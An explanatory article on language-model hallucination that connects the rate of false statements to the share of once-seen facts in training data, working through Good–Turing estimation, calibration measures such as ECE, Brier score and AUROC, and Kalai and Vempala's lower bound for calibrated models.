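# Calibrated confidence in rare, one-off facts and the hallucination problem

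## One-off facts, hallucination and calibrated confidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement by a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models hallucinate more often about subjects that few documents mention. Since 2024, theoretical work has linked the rate of hallucination to the share of facts that appear only once in the text a model learns from. This work depends on calibration, an idea from weather forecasting. A calibrated source is right as often as its stated probabilities imply.

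In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three popular models in May 2025, without web search, for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Llama produced "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", DeepSeek "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and ChatGPT a title about boosting and online algorithms. Kalai's dissertation, written at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Any of the three wrong titles would suit a thesis in his field, so a reader can't easily spot the error. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew the date. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

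Large models seldom make this sort of mistake about Albert Einstein, whose birthday stands in a great many documents. A private person's birthday may stand in one obituary and nowhere else. A fact that appears exactly once in a body of data is a singleton, or, in the vocabulary of Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a monofact. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of observations, so that a fact with fifty mentions counts fifty times in the denominator. (Kalai's dissertation title is rare but probably no singleton. As Kalai and Vempala point out, even papers that nobody cites tend to turn up on CVs, university pages and publication indexes.)

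Sources define "hallucination" differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, first describes hallucinations as untrue answers that a model "confidently generates", and a few lines later as plausible false statements, without mentioning confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word only for confident errors, so a wrong date with an honest "I'm not sure, but possibly" before it is not a hallucination by their definition. The mathematical results use the broader sense.

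### What a model learns from text

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far (strictly, to each token, which may be a piece of a word), and it writes by choosing one word after another. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a very large collection of text. This produces a base model. The model receives only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking sentences as true or false, and has to approximate the whole distribution from them.

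A model can predict text well and still write false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard's language model is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because nearly all combinations of diner, dish, place and day never happened.

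Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model answers. Typically, people or other models rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers can use post-training to encourage abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, though it does not remove them all.

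The benefit of better training depends on the kind of fact. A systematic fact follows from rules that a model can learn. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if that pair never appeared in its training data. An arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. OpenAI illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled pictures, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm, however advanced, will do well on new pictures.

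Models also fail on systematic facts, but for different reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before it answers, reliably got 1. R1 avoided the error by using a better method, without any new information about the world. But a better method can't recover the birthday of a stranger whose obituary was never in the training text, so the model needs another source, or it has to guess or abstain.

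### Why large text collections hold so many singletons

Word counts suggest that even a collection the size of the web contains many things only once. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in natural text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are extremely common and most are rare. *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (2019) restates the law: of the N distinct words in a text, about N/n occur at least n times. About N/2 therefore occur at least twice, which leaves about N/2 that occur exactly once. *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2023) also puts the share of words that occur once at about half, with the caveat that very large collections follow Zipf's law well only for the more common words.

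The words that occur only once are half of the distinct words, but they make up much less than half of the text. The total length of the text is the sum of N/n for every n from 1 to N, which is about N × (ln N + 0.58) words. The singleton rate is therefore 1 / (2 × (ln N + 0.58)), or about 3.5% when N is a million. Mistaking "half of all items occur once" for the singleton rate would overstate it by a factor of more than ten.

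*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often the names of 215 countries and territories appear in the training text of OLMo-2, an open language model. These counts also follow a Zipf-like curve with a long tail. Facts about private individuals presumably lie much further out in the tail. Kalai and Vempala suggest imagining that half of all posts about who ate what, and where, occur exactly once, and they mention public meeting notes as another source of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. The half is a supposition, but it illustrates that each kind of fact has its own singleton rate.

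Developers also raise the rate by removing duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the same open series, describes three passes over its web text, which delete exact copies, near-copies, and repeated passages inside documents. Together they cut the web collection by 75%, from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If forty local news sites carried the same obituary word for word, only one copy may remain, making the birthday in it a singleton, but most mentions of a birthday would survive if forty journalists each wrote it up in their own words. Some developers partly reverse this step. The pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies but records the cluster's size, and can then repeat documents in the training mix based on that size.

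Counting mentions of a fact is hard because the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) linked each mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia to a unique identifier, including mentions such as "the team" that a search for "Buffalo Bills" would miss. The marked-up text contains about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. The small models they trained on it scored 7.4% overall on a set of factual questions and 66% on those whose subject and answer often occur together, as Einstein's name and birthday do, unlike a stranger's.

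### Measuring calibration

The standard picture of calibration comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. He is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when he says 30%, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Checking this doesn't require knowing the "true" probability of rain on any particular day.

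Answer calibration applies this to questions, so that among answers given with confidence p, a share p is correct. A model's confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to words, from a number it outputs when prompted, or from the share of repeated attempts that agree. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the tester must first group different phrasings of the same answer. "Calibration" also has a generative meaning, which is whether the probability that a model will produce a statement matches the statement's probability in the source text. The exact definition comes later with the theorem about singletons, which uses this meaning.

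Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers 1–5 (four right) | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence in answers 6–10 (two right) | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

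Expected calibration error measures miscalibration, the distance from perfect calibration. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, one sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

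Model B is 10 points too confident on the first five answers and 30 points too confident on the rest, for an average gap of 0.20. Models A and C have no gap in either group.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe, and forecasters do get the best expected Brier score by stating their actual probability. His version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, double the scale above. On that scale, the forecaster in his ten-forecast example scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% (it rained on three of the ten occasions) would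 have scored 0.42.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

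Model C gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a user find the four errors, because any cut-off keeps all ten answers or none. With Model A, a user could keep the first five answers, four of which are right. Yona and colleagues use the same constant 60% to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, but the point is much older. Dawid observed that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, called such a forecaster "clearly useless" once that frequency is known.

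DeGroot and Fienberg also proved that any score that rewards honest probabilities, including the Brier score, splits into a part for calibration and a part for what they call refinement, which is closely related to discrimination. Model B's score of 0.25 is 0.05 for miscalibration plus 0.20 for imperfect refinement. Model A's 0.20 and Model C's 0.24 are entirely for imperfect refinement. In practice, the calibration part is usually easier to fix. Relabelling B's 90% as 80% and its 70% as 40% turns it into Model A. Guo and colleagues found that a correction with a single adjustable number often brought overconfident image and document classifiers close to calibration. Relabelling can't help Model C, because it gives every answer the same number.

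A well-calibrated program can still make many false statements. Suppose a program guesses a random birthday for each of 3,650 strangers and gives each guess a confidence of 1/365. It will get about ten right, which makes its calibration excellent, but about 3,640 of its statements will be false. Whether these mislead readers depends on whether the program shows its confidence along with each date.

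### One fact, one outcome

All these measures require many answers. If a model gives 90% to a date in an obituary and the date is wrong, this doesn't prove miscalibration, because a calibrated model should get one in ten such answers wrong. A single case can refute only a claim of complete certainty. Even ten cases are few, since a source whose true accuracy is 80% will get exactly eight out of ten right only about 30% of the time. The model also has little evidence for a singleton, because the fact appeared only once, in a document that may have had it wrong.

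The usual solution is to pool a fact with others that received the same confidence, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of pool. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right. If half concern well-documented facts and 49 of those 50 are right, then only 31 of the 50 answers about obscure facts are right, or 62%. The model is calibrated overall but badly overconfident on the facts users are least able to check. Dawid's comparison of forecasts with outcomes allows for this, because it applies to any selection of days chosen before knowing whether it rained. A forecaster can be calibrated on the whole sequence but not on part of it.

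For language models, the most important way to select facts here is by how often each one occurred in training. Outsiders can seldom do this because, as Gottesman and colleagues note, records of where a given piece of knowledge appears in the training text are rarely available. Much of the experimental work therefore uses synthetic facts whose frequency the researchers set themselves.

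## Estimating how much has never been seen

The missing mass is the probability that the next observation from a source is something not yet seen. For birthdays, it is the chance that the next mention of a birthday concerns someone whose birthday has not been mentioned before. Counting the facts in a collection doesn't directly show how much lies outside it, but the singletons, the facts that occur only once, give a good estimate of the missing mass. A missing mass of 0.2 means that the next mention has a 20% chance of concerning someone new, not that a fifth of all people are absent from the collection. The absent people may far outnumber those present, because the source mentions each of them so rarely.

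The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are for people mentioned only once. The estimate is 200/1,000, or 0.2, so about one in five further mentions should name a new person. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people the source might mention.

Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, retell Good's account of the problem. Part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence, which someone picked from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. People tended to pick entries that others had used before, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current, unknown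 entry was to be on a list of entries already used. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis with his permission in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), giving Turing "a very large part of the credit". In it, he wrote mainly about animal species, but he also tried the method on words and chess openings.

| Good's sample | Observations | Distinct items | Singletons | Estimated missing mass |
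|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 6.8% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12.3% |
| Openings of published chess games | 385 | 174 | 126 | 32.7% |

Half of the distinct newspaper words appear only once, as Zipf's law predicts, but a reader who knew all 6,001 words would meet a new one only about once in every 15 words. A chess player who learned all 174 openings would fail to recognise about a third of the openings in later games.

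### Why singletons measure what is missing

If we remove one of the 1,000 birthday mentions, its person is missing from the other 999 exactly when the mention is a singleton. Repeating this for every mention gives 200 new ones out of 1,000. Each trial is a fair test of whether a fresh mention names a new person, because the removed mention came from the same source as the others. Strictly, the result describes a collection of 999 mentions, but one more makes very little difference.

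The size of that difference follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of observations and p the probability that any one of them is a particular fact. The fact occurs exactly once with probability N × p(1−p)^(N−1), because any of the N observations could be the one that contains it, and the other N−1 must all be something else. Adding this up over all facts gives the expected number of singletons. Dividing by N gives

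expected singleton rate = Σ p(1−p)^(N−1)

A fact is absent from the whole collection with probability (1−p)^N, and an absent fact adds p to the missing mass. Therefore

expected missing mass = Σ p(1−p)^N

The second sum has one more factor of (1−p) in each term, so the difference between them is

Σ p(1−p)^(N−1) × [1 − (1−p)] = Σ p × p(1−p)^(N−1)

N × p(1−p)^(N−1) is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and p(1−p)^(N−1) can't exceed 1/N. The values of p add up to 1, so the whole difference is at most 1/N. In a collection of 1,000 mentions, the singleton rate is therefore too high by at most 0.001 on average. The argument holds for any set of probabilities, whether or not they follow Zipf's law.

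### How far off one sample can be

The calculation averages over many possible samples, but a researcher usually has only one, and it may be unusual. McAllester and Schapire proved that, for any distribution, the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass is still small with high probability. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to (ln N)/√N. The proof uses the fact that common items almost certainly appear in the sample, so only rare ones can contribute to the missing mass. Replacing one observation with another then changes the singleton rate and the missing mass only slightly, and a quantity that no single observation can change much is rarely far from its average.

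Their two-sided bound is too loose for small samples. For 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, it allows an error larger than 1, which rules out nothing. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, derives a tighter bound from later work by McAllester and Luis Ortiz. With probability at least 1−γ,

|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

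For 1,000 mentions and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.16, so with an estimate of 0.2 the missing mass could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36. For a million mentions, the margin falls to about 0.005. Typical errors are smaller, because the bound also has to cover the least favourable distribution and an unlucky sample. In large samples, the average squared error is at most about 0.61/N, so the root-mean-square error for 1,000 mentions is at most about 0.025.

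*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) gives a new proof that the average squared error can fall in proportion to 1/N. The same rate applies to the unseen part of any category fixed in advance, such as the birthdays of people from one town.

An error of 0.005 matters little if the missing mass is 0.2, but a great deal if it is 0.0001. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can guarantee a small percentage error for every distribution, however large the sample. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples but have missing masses in the ratio 7 to 5. The chance of such a sample doesn't shrink to zero as N grows. Given such a sample, any method must give the same answer for both distributions, so it will be substantially wrong about at least one. Their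 examples have thin tails, where probabilities fall off very quickly. For heavy-tailed distributions that roughly follow a power law, earlier work by Ohannessian and Munther Dahleh had shown that the percentage error of the Good–Turing estimate does shrink to zero. This is reassuring for facts in text to the extent that their frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve.

### What a singleton is worth

Leaving one observation out also shows how much probability belongs to facts already in the collection. Suppose that, besides the 200 singletons, 60 people have exactly two mentions each. If we leave out one of those 120 mentions, its person appears exactly once among the rest. So in 120 of the 1,000 trials, the mention left out matches someone seen once. This suggests that the 200 singletons together account for about 0.12 of future mentions, rather than 0.2, their share of the observed mentions.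 Each singleton therefore counts as 120/200, or 0.6, of an observation.

Good's general formula for the adjusted count r* of a fact seen r times is

r* = (r+1) × N(r+1) / N(r)

where N(r) is the number of distinct facts seen exactly r times. The estimated probability of the fact is r*/N, so a singleton in the example has a probability of 0.0006, not 0.001. The discount makes room for the missing mass, since all the estimated probabilities must add up to 1.

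The observed frequency of singletons should be discounted because luck helped to put them in the sample. Many people each had a small chance of being mentioned, and the collection includes those who happened to be. In Good's newspaper sample, a reader who learned every word would meet an unknown word in new text 6.8% of the time. A reader who skipped the 2,976 singletons and learned only the other 3,025 words would meet one 11.6% of the time. Skipping the singletons therefore adds less than five percentage points, although they made up 6.8% of the sample.

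Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, tested the formula on pairs of adjacent words from a 44-million-word collection of 1988 news agency articles. Each occurrence of a pair was assigned at random to one of two halves. About two million distinct pairs occurred exactly once in the first half. The formula predicted that these would occur an average of 0.446 times each in the second half, and the actual average was 0.448. For pairs seen twice, the prediction was 1.26 and the actual average was 1.25.

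The formula works less well for high counts, which few items share. If some people have ten mentions but nobody has exactly eleven, the formula gives the people with ten an adjusted count of zero. Good therefore recommended smoothing the values of N(r) first. Gale and Sampson do this by fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, but keep the raw values for the lowest counts, where the raw values are reliable. *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (Orlitsky and Suresh, 2015) explains that practitioners often use ordinary frequencies for common items instead. The estimate of the missing mass avoids the problem because it uses only N(1), which is usually the largest value of N(r).

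Everything so far counts only exact matches, but with text, a researcher may also want to count near-duplicates. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the chance that a new observation falls close to some value seen exactly k times, under any fixed definition of "close". The leave-one-out method still works, even though one observation may be close to several values at once. For k up to half the sample size, its worst-case average squared error is of order √k/N, the same as for exact matches.

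### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an older method for scarce evidence in the 18th century, when he considered the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event happened on s of n occasions, his rule of succession gives it a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) on the next. The rule follows from treating every possible long-run frequency, from 0 to 1, as equally likely before seeing any data. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the rule never reaches certainty. It gives 2/3 after a single success and 11/12 after ten successes in a row.

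With k possible outcomes instead of two, the same reasoning gives an outcome seen r times a probability of (r+1)/(N+k). For birthdays in text, nobody knows k, the number of people the source might mention. Suppose the 1,000 mentions cover 400 different people. The rule then gives everyone unseen a combined probability of (k−400)/(1,000+k), which is 0.87 if there are 10,000 possible people and 0.999 if there are a million. It equals the Good–Turing estimate of 0.2 only if k is 750. With 10,000 possible people, the rule also gives someone with 50 of the 1,000 mentions a probability of less than 0.5%, although that person accounts for 5% of the sample.

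The rule can give poor estimates even when k is known. Its starting assumption makes it very unlikely that a few outcomes dominate while thousands are rare, which is the usual pattern in language. Orlitsky and Suresh simulated samples of 1,000 to 50,000 draws from 10,000 possible outcomes and gave the rule the correct k. The rule did well when they generated the probabilities according to its starting assumption, but poorly on Zipf-like distributions. A combination of Good–Turing and ordinary frequencies came close to the best achievable result on all six distributions they tried. Gale and Sampson report that adding one to every count in real language data gave estimates that were sometimes wrong by a factor of several thousand.

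Good explained that methods of this kind leave out most of the evidence. They estimate an item's probability from its own count, the sample size and k. The Good–Turing estimate also uses the number of other items with the same count, and many items seen only once suggest that much remains unseen. Rules like Laplace's are better suited to a short, known list of outcomes, such as rain or no rain. Good suggested to Gale and Sampson that adding a constant might be appropriate when there are fewer than about fifty kinds of item, such as the letters of an alphabet.

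### Limits of the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate is based on how often things occur, regardless of whether they are true. If a researcher counts each person–date pair as a separate fact, and one newspaper misprints a famous actor's birthday, the wrong date becomes a singleton and raises the estimate. *NOVA* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a model's own outputs, where the estimate gives the chance that the next output is new to the batch, whether or not it is valid.

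The estimate also covers the unseen facts as a group. A missing mass of 0.2 might be spread over 2,000 people with a probability of 0.0001 each, or over two million people with a probability of 0.0000001 each, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also isn't the probability that a particular claim about an unseen person is false.

Other knowledge can sometimes help divide the missing mass among the unseen types. Gale and Sampson analysed 34,204 noun phrases under a grammatical scheme that allowed 1,944 types, of which only 74 occurred. Twelve types occurred only once, so the missing mass was about 0.00035. Dividing it equally would have given each unseen type a probability of about 1.9 in ten million. Gale and Sampson instead multiplied the frequencies of each type's grammatical features. This gave about 5 in a million for the type that includes the words "and he" in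 "my son and he were room-mates", and about 1 in a billion for the type that includes the exclamation "These dead!" The method works because the features of a phrase are partly systematic, unlike a stranger's birthday, which is arbitrary.

Finally, the mathematics assumes that observations are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Kalai and Vempala make the same assumption about training documents when they use the singleton rate to derive their lower bound on hallucination. Real text often violates it. Suppose every obituary appears in exactly two newspapers and a collection includes both copies. Each birthday then appears at least twice, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, even though the next obituary will almost certainly concern someone new. Deleting one copy of each obituary turns every birthday into a singleton and raises the estimate to 1, although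 what the newspapers will print next hasn't changed. Gale and Sampson's test on news articles couldn't reveal this kind of error, because random assignment made the two halves alike. They called the effect of such dependence in natural language "an unexplored issue".

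## Why a calibrated language model must produce some falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must state falsehoods at a rate close to the singleton rate of its training data, even if that data contains no errors. The proof uses only the statistics of the data and a definition of calibration, so the result applies to any kind of model, however it is trained. However, the proof relies on a very simplified picture of text and a nonstandard definition of "calibrated".

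### A simplified world

Kalai and Vempala imagine an unchanging source that never produces a falsehood and whose documents each contain at most one arbitrary fact, such as who ate what and where on a certain day. The model is trained on n independent documents from this source, then writes documents without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the probability that such a document contains a false statement.

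This setting excludes several familiar causes of hallucination, including errors in the training text, outdated information and misleading prompts such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no model can truthfully continue. Any falsehoods that remain must have another cause.

The proof needs two further assumptions, sparsity and regularity. Sparsity means that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. For every lunch someone ate, for example, there are many others they could have eaten. Regularity means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and would appear equally often in the source on average.

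Facts can still differ greatly in frequency. Suppose someone picks a million facts at random from a huge list of possible statements and gives them Zipf-like frequencies in random order. Some facts will be thousands of times more common than others, but the training data contains no information about which unseen statements are true.

Regularity fails if people are predictable. A model could learn that someone eats the same lunch every day and correctly state what they ate on a day missing from its training data. Birthdays are a milder exception. If the data gives a person's birthday, every other date must be false for that person, but any date is possible for someone the data doesn't mention. Kalai and Vempala allow for such differences with a factor r. The most likely unseen statement can be at most r times as likely to be true as the average one. If half of the people are missing from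 the training data, r is about 2 for birthdays.

### Generative calibration

Generative calibration compares the probability that a model produces a statement with the probability that the source does. To check it, one puts all statements that the model produces with equal probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the source's average:

model's probability for each statement in a group = source's total probability for the group / number of statements in the group

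Kalai and Vempala call this averaging within groups a "coarsening" of the source's distribution. They measure miscalibration by adding up the absolute differences between the model's probability for each statement and the average for its group, then halving the total. The result lies between 0 and 1.

In a small example, the source produces only the facts A, B and C, while D is a falsehood. The training data happens to contain A and B but not C.

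| | Source | Spreading model | Repeating model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, seen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B (true, seen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C (true, unseen) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D (false, unseen) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Miscalibration | | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Nothing in the training data distinguishes C from D, so the spreading model divides the missing mass of 0.2 equally between them. This makes it calibrated, but one in ten of its statements is false. The repeating model makes no errors, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass. The uniform model is also calibrated even though it has learned nothing, which shows that calibration is a weak requirement.

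A model that copied the source exactly would be calibrated and produce no falsehoods, but a training method could find it only by luck. If there were 999 falsehoods like D, the spreading model would give each of the 1,000 unseen statements a probability of 0.0002. Its hallucination rate would then be 0.1998, almost all of the missing mass.

A real model rarely gives two statements exactly the same probability. Kalai and Vempala therefore sort statements by probability and group them into bins that each cover roughly the same share of the model's output. Their result holds for any number of bins.

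The definition applies calibration to statements, regardless of their wording, because a model can be calibrated word by word and still produce mostly gibberish. Older "trigram" models, which predict each word from the two before it, naturally do this. However, calibration over statements may be intractable to measure for a real model, because a tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of wording each statement.

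### The bound

With probability at least 1−δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here, n is the number of training documents, which is also the denominator of the singleton rate. Miscalibration is the generative kind defined above. The number m describes sparsity, with at most e^(−m) facts for every possible falsehood. The largest acceptable chance that an unusual set of facts or an unlucky sample of documents makes the bound fail is δ, which is 0.01 for 99% confidence. If regularity holds only approximately, the sparsity term 3e^(−m)/δ is multiplied by r.

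Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2, there are 100 million documents, and there is at most one fact for every million falsehoods. At 99% confidence, the sparsity term is 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01, or 0.0003, and the sampling-error term is √(6 × ln 600 / 100,000,000), or about 0.0006. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.199. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum falls to 0.049. Once miscalibration reaches 0.2, the bound no longer rules out a model that never hallucinates.

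The two small terms can become large. With only 1,000 documents, the sampling term would be 0.196, which would cancel almost all of the singleton rate. The sparsity term can also be large, for example when a statement gives a birthday without the year. There is then one true date for every 365 false ones, and at 99% confidence the term is 3 / (365 × 0.01), or 0.82, even with r equal to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Adding the year of birth gives about 30,000 possible dates per person and reduces the term to about 0.01. The theorem is therefore most informative about detailed statements, which can be wrong in many ways.

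Kalai and Vempala extend the bound to several types of fact, each with its own singleton rate, measured as a share of all documents. If 1% of documents report what someone ate, and half of those reports are singletons, false meal reports must make up about 0.5% of a calibrated model's output. If the model writes meal reports as often as the source does, about half of them will be false.

### Why the bound holds

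The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the singleton rate to approximate the missing mass. The sampling term accounts for the possibility that the singleton rate is higher than the missing mass.

A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the source does. Calibration fixes the total probability of each group, so probability can move from unseen to seen statements only within a group that contains both. Suppose a group contains 1,000 seen facts and a billion unseen statements. Averaging divides the group's probability equally among them, so the seen facts get only about a millionth of it. Unseen statements could lose a larger share of their probability in a group with many seen facts and few unseen statements, but those few probably had very little to begin with, because regularity spreads the missing mass thinly over an enormous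 number of statements. The average loss over all groups is at most e^(−m). A miscalibrated model can reduce the probability of unseen statements further, but by no more than the amount of its miscalibration.

Nearly all of these unseen statements are false, because sparsity means at most a fraction e^(−m) of them are facts. Regularity means no training method can pick out the true ones better than chance, so on average at most e^(−m) of the model's probability falls on unseen facts. The rest of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods.

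The hallucination rate is therefore at least the missing mass minus the miscalibration, apart from losses that average at most 2e^(−m). Kalai and Vempala turn this average into a guarantee using Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k times its average. They reserve two thirds of δ for this step and one third for sampling error, so k is 3/(2δ), and multiplying 2e^(−m) by k gives the sparsity term, 3e^(−m)/δ. Markov's inequality often gives a very loose bound. For birthdays without the year, the average loss is at most 2/365, or about 0.005, but the 99% guarantee has to allow for a loss of 0.82.

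### A model that memorises every fact it has seen

Kalai and Vempala also showed that no general proof could give a much higher minimum hallucination rate. They describe a model that memorises every fact in its training data. With probability equal to the singleton rate, it outputs a random unseen statement. Otherwise, it outputs a random seen fact, so it is as likely to choose a stranger's birthday as Einstein's. This makes it a poor predictor of text, but it is almost perfectly calibrated. With 100 million documents and 99% confidence, its miscalibration is at most 3 × √(ln 400 / 100,000,000), or about 0.0007. Its hallucination rate is never higher than the singleton rate.

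This model gets every seen fact right, including the singletons. The unavoidable errors concern facts that were never in the training data, and the singletons only help to estimate how often such facts come up. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model with a singleton rate of 0.2 must get a fifth of its singletons wrong.

Deleting the singletons would therefore increase the missing mass. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 birthday mentions were singletons. Removing them would reduce the measured singleton rate to zero, but those 200 people would also be missing from the data. By Good's formula, they are expected to account for about 0.12 of future mentions, so the missing mass would rise from about 0.2 to about 0.32.

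Real models also make mistakes about facts they saw in training, partly because their memory is limited. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied how best to use limited memory to distinguish arbitrary facts from non-facts. They proved that, even with optimal training on perfect data, the most efficient strategy is to give some non-facts high confidence rather than to abstain or forget. Real references to books and articles usually appear more than once in the training data, so Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may also explain why models invent them. Their theorem doesn't cover such errors, which can push the hallucination rate above the minimum it sets.

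### How calibration can be both cause and cure

Other researchers propose calibration as a remedy for hallucination. Hu and colleagues treat hallucination as a common form of miscalibration and want developers to make calibration a main goal of training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to train models this way and reports that even small models can learn to be calibrated. Vempala himself, in a talk about his later work with Kalai and colleagues, recommends what he calls "behavioral calibration".

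This isn't a contradiction because the remedy concerns answer calibration, which is about how confident a model is in its answers rather than how often it produces them. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. Suppose again that the missing mass is 0.2 and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

| Model | Generative calibration | Answer calibration | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
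| Memorises seen facts, guesses the rest, and gives everything 100% confidence | Good | Poor | About 20% of output |
| Does the same, but gives its guesses almost no confidence | Good | Good | About 20% of output, marked as guesses |
| Repeats seen facts with 100% confidence and otherwise says "I don't know" | Poor | Good | None |

The abstaining model has a generative miscalibration of 0.2 because the source never says "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala point out that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training text has no such retractions. Imitating the source therefore discourages abstention. (The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues allows for questions and "I don't know" answers.)

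The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse because a base model's probability of giving an answer can also serve as its confidence that the answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence by repeated sampling and reports that base models are "remarkably calibrated" over the meanings of their answers. If the training text usually answers questions correctly, a model that imitates it well gives each answer with roughly the probability that the answer is right. A base model that gives each possible birthday of a stranger a probability of about 1/365 can therefore be calibrated in both senses, although nearly every date it outputs is wrong.

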